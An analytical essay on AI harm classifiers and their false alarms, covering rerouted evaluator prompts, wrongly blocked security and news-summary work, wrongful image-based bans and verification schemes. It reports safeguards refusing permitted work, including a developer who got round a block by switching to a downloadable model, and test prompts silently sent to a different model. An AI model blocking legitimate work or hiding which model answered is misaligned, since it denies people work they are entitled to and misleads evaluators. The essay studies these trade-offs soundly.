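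Thresholds still affect how many errors a customer sees, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give better guidance on setting them. Their five million queries leave very little random error in the averages, but mistakes in the datasets' labels carry over into the results however many queries are run. The results also don't show how many posts a given platform would wrongly remove, since that depends on how often its users write about these groups or reclaim slurs.

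A chatbot is harder to audit when its classifiers also screen the auditors' prompts. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the reroute rate was 100%, so a tester who overlooked the reroutes would have published Opus 4.8's results as Fable 5's. Some evaluators also withheld their private test prompts because Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic says it uses these records to find attacks and reduce false positives, and that it logs all human access to them.

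### People whom a system wrongly flagged

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy ways to make his own product more secure. The tool found a weakness that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He had run into the problem before, because he needs to know whether published attacks could be adapted against his services. In the end he used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download and run, to demonstrate the weakness and help fix it.

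An attacker would also want to know whether a published attack works against those services. A classifier that receives only the request cannot confirm who owns the product, so its score may have been as good as the text allowed. Whatever triggered the action, the main failure was probably in the policy and threshold, which treated security work in general as too risky. The action also interrupted the repair, which left the product exposed for longer. The account comes from one angry customer and does not show how many attackers the same setting stopped.

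Mike Loukides, who writes for the technical publisher O'Reilly, had a Claude routine that read about a dozen technology news sites each day and summarised the important articles. After he had used it for a couple of months, a safeguard stopped it. Technology news often covers hacking and security flaws, so a likely explanation is that the classifier reacted to those words or topics. If so, the score was wrong, because the text made clear that the task was to summarise published news, which gives an attacker little help, whoever asks for it.

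Image classifiers and image matching have led to more serious consequences. In July 2026, the press reported that Discord, a messaging service, had wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. Its system compared images with known prohibited material, and a fault caused it to skip the human review that should have come before a ban. Matching looks for copies of particular images, whereas the classifiers discussed so far estimate harm from patterns in labelled examples. False matches will occur at any practical setting, and the review exists to catch them. The wrongful bans were therefore a failure in how the system acted on matches. They are not evidence about harm classifiers' scores, but the same fault could turn any classifier's false flags into bans.

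The New York Times reported a different kind of failure in August 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's groin at a nurse's request before a medical consultation. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

Google's software could flag new images as well as copies of known ones, so it had to judge new images by their appearance. A medical photograph can look the same as an abusive one, and the picture does not show why it was taken. The high score was therefore understandable, although the father's purpose was not abusive. Human review did not help, probably because a reviewer who sees only the image has no more information than the classifier. Google's clearest failure was keeping the account closed after the police had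 supplied the missing context. Discord could have prevented its wrongful bans by restoring a step it had already designed, but Google needed a way to take new evidence into account.

### Verification schemes

Operators have responded to complaints from professionals by exempting people they have checked. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic says it manually vets some users and lets them use models without the blocking classifiers. It examines whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how well they protect information.

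Claude Mythos 5, meant for such users, is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Separating the permissions limits the damage if someone gains unauthorised access to a biologist's account.

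Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security work. Techtipsy objects that applicants wait several business days, must show an identity card or passport, lose any exemption from data retention and may still be turned down. Identity checks guard against attackers who claim to own the target, and records let the operator investigate an approved user who turns out to be an attacker. But a developer who needs to fix a weakness today cannot wait, and a small firm may have little beyond its website to prove it is legitimate.

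Verification supplies information that the text lacks, but it does not repair a classifier that reacts to the wrong words. Loukides should not need identity verification to summarise the news. An operator that sends all complaints to a verification scheme also loses the chance to find such errors, because approved users stop producing flags and the faulty classifier still applies to everyone else.

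Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* describes a newer scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened to eligible businesses for testing on 23 November 2026. The system looks for signs of misuse across many requests, because attackers can split an operation into steps that each seem harmless. When it finds a suspicious pattern, the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back. The conversations stay in the customer's storage, and Anthropic receives only information about them, such as the category of harm and the status of the case.

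A company's security team can find out whether an employee had permission to test a server, which a classifier can't determine from the request. This makes the scheme a better remedy for ambiguous requests than a stricter or looser threshold. However, Anthropic has to rely on the customer's answer, and a team might wrongly clear a colleague or be involved in the misuse itself. The scheme also doesn't help people who have no employer to vouch for them.

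### The case for accepting false alarms

Anthropic defends its broad safeguards by arguing that its most capable models could give attackers help that an internet search could not. Much advanced work in biology and cybersecurity has both harmless and harmful uses, and well-funded attackers have good reason to keep looking for gaps. The company doubts that anyone can block every method of attack, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect attackers before they do large-scale damage. Broad classifiers help because an attacker who has to make hundreds of attempts is easier to notice.

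Under the cost rule, if a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, an operator should act on any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Nearly every flag at that threshold will be false, so low precision alone is not an argument against the classifier. Rerouting strengthens this case by making each false alarm less harmful. Anthropic also says it preferred to release Fable 5 early with overly broad safeguards. If the alternative was a later release, a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off because of the launch.

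The argument is much stronger for rerouting than for bans, which harm an innocent user far more. It also depends on how much harm each additional flag prevents. Suppose a stricter threshold reroutes another 100,000 harmless requests and stops one dangerous one. That may be a good trade if the answer would have enabled an attack and the sender could not have found it elsewhere. If a freely available model would have given the same answer, the stricter threshold would inconvenience 100,000 people and prevent almost no harm.

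Techtipsy argues that criminals already use models without safeguards. His repair supports this for simple tasks, since GLM 5.3 could do the work, but it is weak evidence about the hardest tasks, where Anthropic claims its models offer something new. His case also shows that a false alarm can reduce security, so an operator who treats false alarms as merely annoying will set the threshold too low.

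An operator can cite a possible catastrophe to justify almost any number of false alarms, unless it also estimates how much the weakest flags reduce the risk. Anthropic's August update provides a partial test. Two months after launch, with the model and the possible catastrophe unchanged, the company decided that it could do without about 85% of the biology reroutes. Either the new classifiers were better at recognising harmless questions, or Anthropic had come to accept a greater risk of missing a dangerous one. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what share of dangerous test requests the old and new classifiers each caught.
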